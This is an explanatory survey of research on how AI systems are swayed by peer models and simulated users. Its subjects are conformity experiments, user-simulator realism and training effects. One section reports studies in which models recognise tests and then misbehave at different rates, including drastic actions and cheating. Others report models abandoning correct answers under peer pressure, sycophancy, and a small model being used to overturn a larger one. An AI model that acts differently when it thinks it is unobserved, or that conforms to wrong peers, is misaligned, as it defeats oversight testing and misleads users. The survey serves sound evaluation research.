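# How AI systems are influenced by other AI systems and simulated partners

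## How one AI system can influence another, and how it is measured

Peer influence between AI systems is the effect of one system's output on what another system then writes or does. It arises wherever programs built on language models exchange messages, check each other's work or see each other's choices. Researchers study it mostly with methods from social psychology. They record a model's answer to a question, show the model what others answered, and ask again. The others may be AI systems, people, or programs that simulate people. Often they are invented, and their answers are just a few lines that a researcher typed into the prompt.

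### Models, agents and peers

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Given a passage, it produces a continuation. A chat assistant is a language model with further training in answering requests. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, so it can read messages, use tools and act over several steps. The loop needs ordinary software around the model to carry out the actions described in its output, feed the results back to it, and store what it will need later. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this software scaffolding in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*.

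A multi-agent system is a group of agents that receive one another's outputs. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company where a human-resources agent processing a new employee has to coordinate with an IT agent that grants access and a finance agent that sets up payroll. In some systems, one agent splits a task and hands the parts to specialists. In others, all the agents work on a shared problem and communicate openly, or each has a standing job and contacts the rest only when jobs overlap. Commercial products already ran several model instances together in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists Claude Research, which coordinates several instances of one model, and Grok 4 Heavy, which runs agents in parallel on the same task. The agents in a system can also have different owners. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan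 and colleagues, 2026) covers deployments that span organisations, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that real-world interaction between agents will soon increase as they take on more work in shared codebases and markets.

In an experiment on influence, the *target model* is the one whose behaviour the researchers test. A *peer* is another agent, real or presented as real, whose output the target model reads.

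A peer can act on the target model only by entering the text that the model processes (for some models the input includes images as well). The exchange leaves the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed, as they were. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, express this as a function with two inputs:

$$\text{output} = f_\alpha(C_\alpha, O_\beta)$$

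Here $\alpha$ is the target model and $C_\alpha$ is its own context, meaning the instructions, the question and anything the model has already written. $O_\beta$ is the output of the peer $\beta$. The peer's influence is the difference $O_\beta$ makes to $\alpha$'s output while $C_\alpha$ stays fixed.

The origin of a peer's words affects the model only to the extent that the text shows it. The line "Person 1: Banana" has the same effect whether an agent generated it, a person typed it or a researcher invented it, so a false label has the same effect as a true one. The influence lasts only while the peer's words, or something the model wrote because of them, remain in the context.

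### Why an answer changes

Suppose the target model answers A, a peer answers B, and the target model then switches to B. The peer may have supplied evidence, such as a missing step in a calculation or a quotation from a document. In that case the evidence caused the switch, and it should have had the same effect with no name attached.

A bare "B" can be evidence too, because the fact that a competent party arrived at B is some reason to think B correct. How strong a reason depends on the peers' reliability and on whether they worked independently. Take a question with two options, and suppose that the target model is right 80% of the time on such questions and each peer 70%. If three independent peers all choose B, the odds in favour of A fall from 4 to

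$$4 \times \left(\frac{0.3}{0.7}\right)^3 \approx 0.31$$

which is a probability of about 24%. Switching is then the right decision, even though every peer is less reliable than the target model. Now suppose instead that the three peers are copies of one model, working from the same prompt, and would always agree. Their three votes carry the weight of one. The odds become $4 \times 0.3/0.7 \approx 1.7$, and A remains the better answer at about 63%. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, warn about this situation: agents may share a model, a prompt or a retrieved document, and their agreement may then amount to one piece of evidence repeated.

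The remaining possibility is that the model followed the peer without an argument or meaningful agreement to justify it. People do something similar. In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished informational influence, where people go along with others to be right, from normative influence, where they do so to avoid conflict or gain acceptance. Arguments and trustworthy agreement are both forms of informational influence.

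*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to language models using a question with no correct answer. The target model plays one of 20 participants in a meeting that will vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt assigns it a private preference for one fruit, tells it that some of the others favour the other fruit, and asks for a vote. The ballot is public and shows each voter's name in one version, and is anonymous in another. The peers' opinions are the same in both, so Bito and colleagues attribute any extra switching under the named ballot to normative influence. A third version adds that the peers have already seen the room's wall colour and lighting, which gives the model a reason to treat them as better informed.

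This comparison can show that wording about social exposure changes the votes, but not whether the model has anything like a wish for acceptance. A model trained on human writing may simply reproduce what people tend to do in such a situation. Hu and Qu use "conformity" only as a name for a pattern of revised answers, which seems safer.

A model that never changed its answers would keep every error it started with, so a changed answer is not a fault in itself. Any fair assessment needs two measures: *resistance*, the share of correct solo answers that a model keeps when peers assert a wrong one, and *receptivity*, the share of wrong solo answers that it corrects when peers assert the right one. Hu and Qu report a harmful revision rate, which is one minus resistance, and a beneficial revision rate, which is the same as receptivity.

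Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with what its human user believes or prefers. Peer influence is similar, but the model follows the answers of third parties, in which the user may have no stake. The two may have overlapping causes. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, suggest that training which rewards deference to human input may shape how models weigh opinions labelled as human, even when those opinions come from other participants and not from the user. The two can also be hard to separate in experiments, because peers' answers often reach the model inside a message from the user. In the fruit vote, for instance, the user's turn reports the peers' opinions. To measure peer influence alone, an experimenter has to pass on such opinions without any hint that the user shares them.

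### The before-and-after experiment

Most experiments on peer influence are variations on one procedure:

1. The target model answers a question before it sees any peer. This is the *solo answer*, the baseline for everything that follows.
2. The researchers insert one or more peers' answers into the text, with or without explanations. Often they also include the model's own solo answer.
3. The model answers the same question again, in the same format.
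4. The researchers count how many answers changed and in which direction, and compare the result with a control run in which the model answered twice but saw no peer.

The control run matters because models change some answers when simply asked again. Hu and Qu therefore include one control that only asks the model to double-check and another that repeats the wrong answer several times without attributing it to a speaker. A line such as "Person 1: The answer is B" combines a speaker with an assertion. The assertion alone may produce much of the change, and in their tests it produced most of it.

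In a hypothetical test, a model answers 200 multiple-choice questions alone and gets 140 right and 60 wrong. Three peers then assert a wrong option on the 140 questions it got right and the right option on the 60 it got wrong.

| Solo answer | Peers assert | Questions | Right after seeing peers | Right after a plain re-ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | A wrong option | 140 | 98 | 126 |
| Wrong | The right option | 60 | 45 | 6 |

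Resistance is 98/140, or 70%, and receptivity is 45/60, or 75%. Of the 42 correct answers that the model gave up, suppose 35 went to the option the peers named and 7 to another wrong option. *Conformity* means giving up the solo answer for the one the group endorses, so only the 35 count, and the conformity rate is 35/140, or 25%. The plain re-ask lost 14 correct answers, or 10%, so the peers account for about 20 of the 30 percentage points of harmful revision. The model's tendency to revise its answers lost 42 correct answers on one set of questions and gained 45 on the other. Which effect would be larger in actual use depends on how often the peers are right.

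Chance complicates the comparison. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a single pair of answers may differ for no reason connected with the peer. Hu and Qu removed this source of noise by always taking the model's most probable option. Laustsen and colleagues kept the randomness and repeated each round ten times per item. They then measured the shift toward an answer $y$ as

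$$\Delta^{y}_{\alpha|\beta} = p^{y}_{\alpha|\beta} - p^{y}_{\alpha}$$

where $p^{y}_{\alpha}$ is the share of solo runs that give $y$ and $p^{y}_{\alpha|\beta}$ is the share after a peer has argued for $y$. If a model labels a sentence sarcastic in 2 of 10 solo runs, and in 9 of 10 runs after a peer has called it sarcastic, the shift is 0.7. A shift can also be negative, when the model holds to its own label more firmly after meeting disagreement. Laustsen and colleagues tally such cases separately, as backfiring, because a single average would let them cancel part of the movement toward the peer. They also ran a check with peers that agreed with the target model, where almost nothing changed.

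### Human subjects, scripted peers and live peers

Most of these designs derive from experiments on people that Solomon Asch described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Seven to nine male students sat in a room and announced in turn which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one were confederates of the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they unanimously named a wrong line. Without such pressure, people err less than 1% of the time. The 123 subjects who faced a unanimous majority accepted its wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices, though about a quarter of them never did. A single opponent had little effect (3.6% errors), but two raised the error rate to 13.6% and three to 31.8%. Further opponents added little. Subjects with one partner who answered truthfully erred a quarter as often as those who faced a unanimous majority. In interviews, some subjects who yielded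 said they had concluded that the others must be right, and some said they had not wanted to spoil the results, so they yielded for more than one reason. *The power of social influence*, itself a replication, reports that many later replications used students in the United States, so comparisons between models and "people" rest on that narrow sample.

Asch's confederates correspond to *scripted peers*, whose messages the experimenters write in advance, so only the target model is running. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) rebuilt the line task this way. Their target model receives an image of a reference line between two candidates, a list of replies from supposed participants, and an instruction to output a single letter. They kept only images that the model judged correctly without the list, so that a later error could not come from inability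 to do the task. Models have an advantage over students as subjects because a researcher can start every trial with a fresh copy that has no memory of earlier trials, so neither boredom nor suspicion builds up.

Scripts let the experimenter alter one thing at a time. Soffer and colleagues show the target model seven wrong answers and vary the group that the text says the respondents belong to. Hu and Qu have the peers choose, for each question, the wrong option that the model itself had rated most probable, so that their error is believable. Scripted trials also cost little to run, and other researchers can repeat them exactly.

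Scripting the peers makes an experiment less realistic. A scripted peer cannot answer an objection and often gives no reasons. Running agents may rarely be as unanimous, or as reliably wrong, as scripted peers. The target model might also detect that it is being tested. Hu and Qu concede this possibility for controlled benchmarks but doubt that it explains their results. Asch had a similar worry about earlier studies, in which psychologists told subjects about a consensus, often a fictitious one, and asked for their opinions again. He suspected that some subjects gave the answers they thought a good subject should give.

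*Live peers* generate their messages during the experiment. In the design of Laustsen and colleagues, two models independently classify the same text and explain their choice. If their labels differ, the target model receives the peer's label and explanation and decides again. The explanations vary in quality as real ones do, and the errors are ones that a model actually makes. But the experimenters do not choose the peer's output, so they have to wait for disagreements to occur. When target and peer are the same model, they can disagree only on texts that it labels inconsistently from one run to the next. Pairs of identical models are therefore tested on less clear-cut texts than mixed pairs, which makes the two kinds of pair harder to compare. The peer also contributes only once, so even here the target model's objections go unanswered.

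## Simulated users in place of humans

A simulated user is a live peer that plays the human in a conversation with an assistant. Unlike the peers described so far, it can answer an objection, because it reads each reply before writing its next message. It continues until it reaches its goal or gives up. Developers and researchers use simulated users to test assistants and, increasingly, to train them.

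### How researchers build one

Researchers usually simulate a user by prompting an ordinary chat model with a persona, a goal and some facts to reveal during the conversation. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used profiles with nine attributes, including age, personality, occupation and spending habits. Each simulated user received one profile and one task, such as planning a trip, and the researchers' program prompted it after every reply to decide whether to end the conversation. The assistant was not given the profile or the details of the task, so it had to learn them from the user's messages.

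By default, a chat model playing a user still writes like an assistant. In early versions of *VERA-MH* (2026), a test for mental-health chatbots, the simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, described their states of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. Later prompts corrected some of this. The prompt in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) forbids politeness and limits most messages to two sentences.

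A second method is fine-tuning, in which researchers train the model further on messages that real people typed to chatbots. Unlike prompting, this requires a large collection of human conversations.

### How the conversation changes

Three studies compared simulated users with people on the same kinds of task. Wang and colleagues collected 1,856 simulated conversations and 2,124 conversations with 146 people about trips, recipes, gifts and learning new skills. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) both used τ-bench, a customer-service test in which the user has to get an order or a flight booking changed.

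| Measure | People | Simulated users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| User turns with a polite word or phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| User turns with a polite word or phrase | 19.9% | 39.2% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| User turns with a question | 9.8% | 18.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |
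| Conversations in which the user's tone is polite | 4.7% | 99.8% | Wang and colleagues |
| Conversations in which the user promises to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% | Wang and colleagues |

Simulated users also volunteer details. In one τ-bench task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the assistant asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number. The human participant typed only the name and postcode, then a user ID when that failed, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered every part of the request in full sentences and mentioned that it did not remember the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message, and finished in three turns.

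How much simulated users differ from people depends on the set-up. In Wang and colleagues' study, simulated users wrote almost five times as much per turn as people did, while Seshadri and colleagues found that the two wrote messages of similar length. Findings on politeness are more consistent.

The evidence on how simulated users respond to mistakes and express frustration is weaker. When the assistant opened the wrong reservation, a human participant repeated "Wrong reservation", whereas GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised and suggested something else to try. Zhou and colleagues found such changes of course in 19.1% of GPT-4o's turns and 8.4% of people's, but they counted by matching words and did not check whether an error had come just before. On a subset of 50 tasks, words of emotion or frustration appeared in 1.3% of turns for both people and a simulated user. Instructions also affect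 how simulated users show frustration. After *VERA-MH* told its simulated users to break off when a chatbot had nothing more to offer, many conversations ended that way.

These habits can change what the assistant does. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a board game in which players could consult an assistant. The assistant was less likely to give people the correct answer when they thought aloud, but more likely to give it to simulated players when they did, perhaps because the simulated players' messages more often contained exact board coordinates.

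### Success rates with people and with simulated users

To find out how much this matters for test results, Zhou and colleagues ran τ-bench with people playing the customer. They recruited 451 participants in the United States, and three different people attempted each of the benchmark's 165 airline and retail tasks. They then had 31 models play the customer on the same tasks. The assistant was always GPT-5.2. After each conversation, a program checks whether the shop's or airline's database is in the correct state and records a pass or a fail.

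The assistant passed 63.6% of the time with people as customers. It passed more often with most general-purpose models as customers, and 77.8% of the time with the most favourable one. The tasks and the assistant stayed the same, so the difference must come from the users.

That comparison concerns averages, which can agree even when a simulator makes easy tasks too easy and hard ones too hard. Both τ-bench studies therefore also report a calibration error, which sorts the tasks into levels of difficulty and averages the gap at each level:

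$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} w_b \left| \hat{p}_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat{p}_{\text{human}}(b) \right|$$

Here $\hat{p}_{\text{sim}}(b)$ and $\hat{p}_{\text{human}}(b)$ are the assistant's success rates at level $b$ with simulated users and with people, and $w_b$ is that level's share of the data. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o had an error of 0.096, or about 10 percentage points, compared with 0.081 between two groups of human participants. By this measure, the better simulators were nearly as close to people as two groups of people were to each other. The 14-point gap in success rates is the extreme case.

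The simulated users resembled people less in how they behaved. For each habit, such as the share of polite turns, Zhou and colleagues scored the match between a model's value $M$ and the human value $H$ as $100 \times 2\min(M,H)/(M+H)$. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48. The researchers combined these scores with the calibration error and the users' ratings of the assistant into an index from 0 to 100. People compared with other people scored 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Outside the GPT series, models that rank higher as chat assistants were not reliably better at playing users.

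Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini a more realistic simulated user by prompting it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and withheld more information at the start. However, it expressed uncertainty in 13% of turns, compared with 7% before the change and 6% for people, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

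The figure for human users has its own weaknesses. The participants were crowd workers carrying out assigned tasks, and they may have misread instructions that a real customer would not need. The program's pass or fail grade is also a poor guide to satisfaction, because participants rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failed. Simulated users cannot replace that human judgement either, since GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's human-likeness far higher than people did.

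### Which people a simulated user resembles

Seshadri and colleagues tested whether simulated users are equally good substitutes for all human users. They first showed that results depend on the choice of simulator. A GPT-4o assistant passed 67.0% of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. They then recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and had each complete four tasks with the same assistant. The tasks came from a pool of 18, chosen so that the assistant's success rates with simulated users were evenly spaced from 0% to 100%.

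That choice fixes the simulated average at 50%. The figure was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap widened to 52.1% against 33.4%, though only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. The dialect gap remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. For young participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria, the figure was between 43% and 47%, with no statistically significant differences between countries.

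The study also reports that simulated users make the hardest tasks look harder than they are. With American participants, the assistant passed 30.8% of the tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs. Part of this gap would appear even with a perfect simulator, because an assistant that fails a task five times will sometimes pass it on the sixth. Chance is a weaker explanation for the result on tasks with a 60% simulated success rate, where success fell to 39.0% with people.

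Even where the totals agree, the failures have different causes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with humans. They blamed the assistant alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with humans, and the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2% respectively. A developer who studied only simulated failures would work mostly on the assistant's execution and see less of what happens when a customer is vague or misunderstands.

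### Training against a simulated user

In training, a simulated user's words affect the assistant's weights as well as its context. During reinforcement learning, the assistant talks to the simulated user many thousands of times, a judge scores each conversation, and an algorithm makes the kinds of reply that scored well more likely. The simulated user determines which situations the assistant practises.

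*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compares four simulated users while holding everything else constant. All the assistants started from the same small, 3-billion-parameter model, and the same two judge models scored them. The first simulated user was a model prompted to role-play a person. The second took its opening message from a real conversation and role-played the rest, and the third added a persona, such as an impatient user. The fourth was the same model fine-tuned on the human side of WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots.

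The researchers then recruited 283 people for writing tasks. At each turn, participants saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose one. They preferred the assistant trained against the plain role-player to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% of those with the assistant trained against the role-player.

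The assistant trained with the role-player did improve with that partner, from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the fine-tuned simulator, however, it scored only 72.9. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5 with that simulator and 88.7 with the role-player, which it had not trained with. Much of what the first assistant had learned was evidently how to do well with one cooperative partner.

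Personas and real opening messages helped, but not enough. On WildBench, a set of tasks from real conversations that model judges score, the assistants beat the untrained one in the following share of cases:

| Simulated user in training | Win rate over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 55.4% |
| Role-player with a real opening message | 59.9% |
| Role-player with a persona | 61.3% |
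| Fine-tuned on human messages | 68.4% |

Using a larger model for the fine-tuned simulator raised the last figure to 75.0%, but using larger models as role-players brought no significant gain. The advantage over the plain role-player was greatest in open-ended work such as creative writing, and Suh and colleagues found no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Their human participants did only writing tasks, so the result with people comes from the kind of work where the choice of simulator matters most.

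Fine-tuning on human messages worked poorly in the τ-bench comparison. Zhou and colleagues tested UserLM-8B, which also learned from WildChat. It scored only 62.0 on their index and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. They blame its limited ability to follow complex instructions. A τ-bench customer must follow a detailed script with names and order numbers, which open conversation does not require, so a simulator can sound like a person and still do the customer's task badly.

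### Shared shorthand between people and models

People who talk to each other repeatedly develop a shorthand, and a simulated user may or may not develop the same one a person would. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with tangrams, which are ambiguous figures made of simple geometric shapes. One partner described a figure and the other tried to pick it out of a grid of ten. After each round, they learned whether the choice was right and swapped roles. Each figure came up five times over 50 rounds. The study compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies, and mixed pairs in which the person did not know whether the partner was human.

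Pairs of people improved from 81% correct to 93%, while their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. They used analogies, such as calling a figure "the ice skater". Pairs of models improved from 56% to 99%, but their descriptions hardly shortened (58 words to 56) and were mostly geometric or mixed geometry with analogy. Pairs of one person and one model began at 54% and had reached only about 70% by the last block. The person often proposed a short name, but the model did not adopt it.

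The way speakers reused wording suggests why. They generally reused more of a description the next time the same figure came up if it had worked before. The exception was GPT-5 describing a figure to a person, where earlier success made no measurable difference to how much it reused.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies and keep its descriptions short. Mixed pairs then wrote messages about as short as those of human pairs, but they were still less accurate and repeated each other's words less. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt did well on every measure. The researchers conclude that partners need similar ways of interpreting a figure before they can build on each other's descriptions, and that imitating a human style does not create this similarity.

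The model pairs in this experiment were copies of one model, so the result does not show that any two AI systems would understand each other. An earlier experiment by Zeng and colleagues, in which one partner did all the describing, found that accuracy in AI pairs fell over time. The later result is still a reason for caution when the same model plays both the assistant and the user, since the two may understand each other in ways that a person would not. This did not inflate scores on τ-bench, where Seshadri and colleagues measured a success rate of 67.8%, at the lower end of their range, with GPT-4o on both sides.

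### Whether a model notices that its partner is simulated

The tangram players could often tell what they were dealing with. Of those paired with the ordinary GPT-5, 83% thought it was an AI, although 59% of those paired with the version that imitated human style took it for a person. Much less is known about whether a model can tell. The direct experiment would keep the task fixed, replace a person's messages with a simulated user's, and measure both whether the assistant recognised the change and whether it then acted differently. None of the 2026 work discussed here does this. (Telling a model outright what its partner is, truthfully or not, is a different experiment, to which the section on stated identity comes.)

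The nearest evidence concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Much of it comes from Anthropic's *Petri*, a tool in which one model, the auditor, plays the user and the surrounding software to see whether another model misbehaves. *Petri 2.0* (2026) lists implausible user behaviour among the cues that reveal a test, along with inconsistent tool responses and obviously planted temptations. The developers rewrote the scenarios and added a filter that sends unrealistic messages back to the auditor for revision. After these changes, the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested fell by a median of 47.3%.

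Misbehaviour stayed at broadly similar rates for most of the ten models tested. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but the developers think this was because the temptations had become easier to overlook. Findings from other tests conflict. Some Claude models misbehaved more when researchers reduced their awareness of being tested, while in other models lower awareness was associated with less worrying behaviour. None of these changes isolates the user's effect, because they alter the scenario as well as the messages.

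*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* comes closer to doing so. Its researchers gave the Petri auditor a generator of more lifelike user messages. Single messages became harder to tell from real ones, but whole conversations did not. The researchers point to the harmful scenarios and the unnatural way the exchange develops over many turns. *ConvApparel* (2026) lists similar signs for a model judging whether a shopper is human, such as perfect recall of everything said and turns that always respond directly to the assistant. These signs are what its designers expect of simulated users, and a judge given such a list can spot one more easily than an assistant in the middle of a task.

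Realistic surroundings seem to matter more than wording. When researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme gave the auditor system prompts, tools and code from real deployments, a judge model found the test more realistic than a genuine conversation in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%. The target model's rate of cheating on its tasks did not change significantly. The realism result reflects the judge's opinion rather than what the target noticed, and the title of a follow-up, *Measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile*, suggests another reason not to rely on it.

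Some developers avoid the problem by using messages that real users have already written. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations from ChatGPT, cut each off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. The model showed signs of evaluation awareness at a rate much closer to that in ordinary use than it did in traditional tests. But the tasks were real as well as the messages, so this result too leaves open how much the simulated partner contributes. The method also covers only one reply, because the user is no longer there to respond.

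### The case for using them anyway

Human participants are slow and expensive. In Wang and colleagues' study, each participant spent two to three hours producing about 15 conversations. A person who repeats a task with a new version of an assistant also remembers the last attempt, while a simulated user can start afresh each time. A simulated user has no private data to protect and isn't harmed when a half-trained chatbot gives bad advice about a mental-health crisis. For safety research, the main benefit is speed. Anthropic says Petri lets researchers test many ideas about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on work for each.

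Human participants can also be poor stand-ins for real users. Wang and colleagues asked some participants to plan how to learn a new skill, and these participants asked vaguer questions than the simulated users did. The researchers suggest that people find it hard to ask specific questions about a skill they do not know.

Inflated scores would do little harm if every assistant's score rose equally, because the better assistant would still rank higher. Neither τ-bench study could test this, since each gave its human participants only one assistant. In the training experiment, the scores did not rise equally. Suh and colleagues' trained assistant scored 20 points higher than the untrained one in conversation with the role-playing partner it had trained with, but people could not tell the two assistants apart. The risk is clearest when researchers use the same simulated user for both training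 and testing, which Suh and colleagues describe as normal practice in earlier work.

They suggest testing each assistant with simulated users it has not trained with, which is inexpensive and, in their data, gave the same ranking as people did. Zhou and colleagues would still add a human check. After a broad comparison with simulated users, they recommend having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

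## Changing an answer after one peer or a group disagrees

### One peer

In the simplest exchange, one model reads one message from another and answers again. Laustsen and colleagues measured the effect of this on seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. The seven were a large and a small version each of Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, plus OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (the number in such names is the count of weights in billions). The models classified statements as positive or negative, answered common-sense questions with yes or no, and classified comments as sarcastic or literal. The datasets for these three tasks contain 238,682 texts in total.

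The shift defined earlier compares ten solo runs with ten runs in which the target model reads a peer's opposing label and explanation next to its own. If a model gives both labels when alone, a peer can push it either way, so the influence score for a text $i$ adds the positive shifts in the two directions:

$$\Delta_{\alpha|\beta}(i) = \Delta^{y}_{\alpha|\beta}(i) + \Delta^{\neg y}_{\alpha|\beta}(i)$$

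Suppose a model labels a comment "sarcastic" in 3 of 10 solo runs and "literal" in 7. The researchers take its "literal" answers and add a peer's argument for "sarcastic". The model now answers "sarcastic" in 8 of 10 runs, a shift of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. They then take its "sarcastic" answers and add a peer's argument for "literal", and the model answers "literal" in 9 of 10 runs, a shift of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The influence score is the sum of the two shifts, 0.7. If the model had adopted the peer's answer in every run, the shifts would have been 0.7 and 0.3, so the highest possible score is 1. If the model had answered "literal" in only 5 of 10 runs in the second test, the shift of −0.2 would have counted toward a separate backfiring score, and the influence score would have been 0.5.

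Most texts are simpler than this, because most of the models nearly always gave the same label in all ten solo runs. The model can then switch in only one direction, and the score is the share of runs in which it does. Laustsen and colleagues average the scores separately for each combination of solo behaviour, such as a target that always answers "literal" facing a peer that always answers "sarcastic". They then give every combination equal weight, however rare it is, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that the target would switch 60% of the time in ordinary use.

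Most scores were above 0.5. The table gives the average for each of the four largest models when the peer was a different model.

| Target model | Sarcasm | Common sense | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Llama 70B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.65 |

The target model mattered more than the peer, with average scores varying about twice as much between target models (a standard deviation of 0.19) as between peers (0.10). Gemma 27B was the most easily swayed of the four models, but also one of the most persuasive.

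Larger models were not consistently more persuasive than smaller ones. They looked more persuasive overall, but mostly because of results from pairs of identical models. When a large and a small version of Gemma or Llama disagreed, the small one had at least as much influence as the large one. Only the small Qwen had little effect on its larger relative. Laustsen and colleagues see this as a security problem, because someone who wants to overturn a large model's decisions may need only a small model.

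Backfiring, a shift away from the peer's label, happened in about 15% of sarcasm exchanges, 12% of common-sense exchanges and 7% of sentiment exchanges. The rate exceeded 40% for some pairs. Backfiring can occur only on texts where the target gave the peer's label in some solo runs, because otherwise that label's share is already zero and cannot fall. Qwen 72B backfired most strongly, so its low influence scores partly reflect movement away from the peer rather than stability. Smaller peers provoked stronger backfiring, perhaps because a poor explanation makes the target's own label look better.

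In further tests on the sarcasm task, the peer's influence depended heavily on what else was in the prompt. When the researchers deleted Qwen 72B's own first answer, Llama 70B's influence over it rose from 0.13 to 0.76. Deleting both models' explanations, leaving only the labels, raised it to 0.53. Neither change made much difference to Qwen's influence over Llama. The researchers also swapped two answers, so that Llama 70B saw gpt-oss-20b's label and explanation presented as its own, and its own presented as the peer's. Llama then moved toward the "peer" less than before (0.43, down from 0.58), while gpt-oss-20b, given the same treatment, moved more (0.39, up from 0.11). Both models favoured what gpt-oss-20b had written, whichever model it was attributed to. Its explanations averaged 23 words and usually contained an argument, while Llama's averaged 7 and often only restated the label.

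Performance was measured against human annotators' labels. The exchange improved it most on sarcasm, the hardest task, and generally lowered it on sentiment, the easiest.

### The first studies of groups

Two studies found that models also conform to groups. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote dialogues in which several scripted participants answer before the model does, as in Asch's experiments. They asked about both facts and matters of opinion. They also made some of the participants' replies sound hesitant, and in one version they chose the participants' answers at random so that there was no majority to follow.

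*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. Six scripted peers answer each question, and the target model answers last. In the plain version, the peers all name the same wrong option. Two other versions add a history of up to five earlier questions. In the Trust version, the peers answer the earlier questions correctly and then all get the current one wrong. In the Doubt version, they answer the earlier questions wrongly and the current one correctly. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly alone but got wrong after seeing the peers' answers.

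| Model | Wrong peers, no history | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

Weng and colleagues call all these figures conformity rates, but the term does not fit the Doubt version, where the peers name the correct option and a model that errs has moved away from the group. The peers' record of mistakes is a good reason to ignore them, but not to give up a correct answer they happen to share. Llama 3 70B gave up more than two-thirds of the correct answers it had given alone. A longer history strengthened both effects. Under Trust, the same model's error rate rose from 33.9% after one earlier question to 44.4% after five.

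### How pressure adds up

BenchForm covers one kind of question and eleven models. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports a larger experiment on 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from three sets. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects. GPQA has 427 difficult multiple-choice science questions. SimpleQA has 4,326 factual questions that require a short answer, with no options to choose from.

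The prompt states that other AI assistants have answered the question and quotes their answers. It leaves out the model's own earlier answer; including that answer strongly protected Qwen 72B against switching. The table shows how often models that were correct when answering alone switched to the peers' answer.

| What the peers wrote | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
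| Three wrong answers and one correct | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong answers, stated plainly | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong answers, stated with certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
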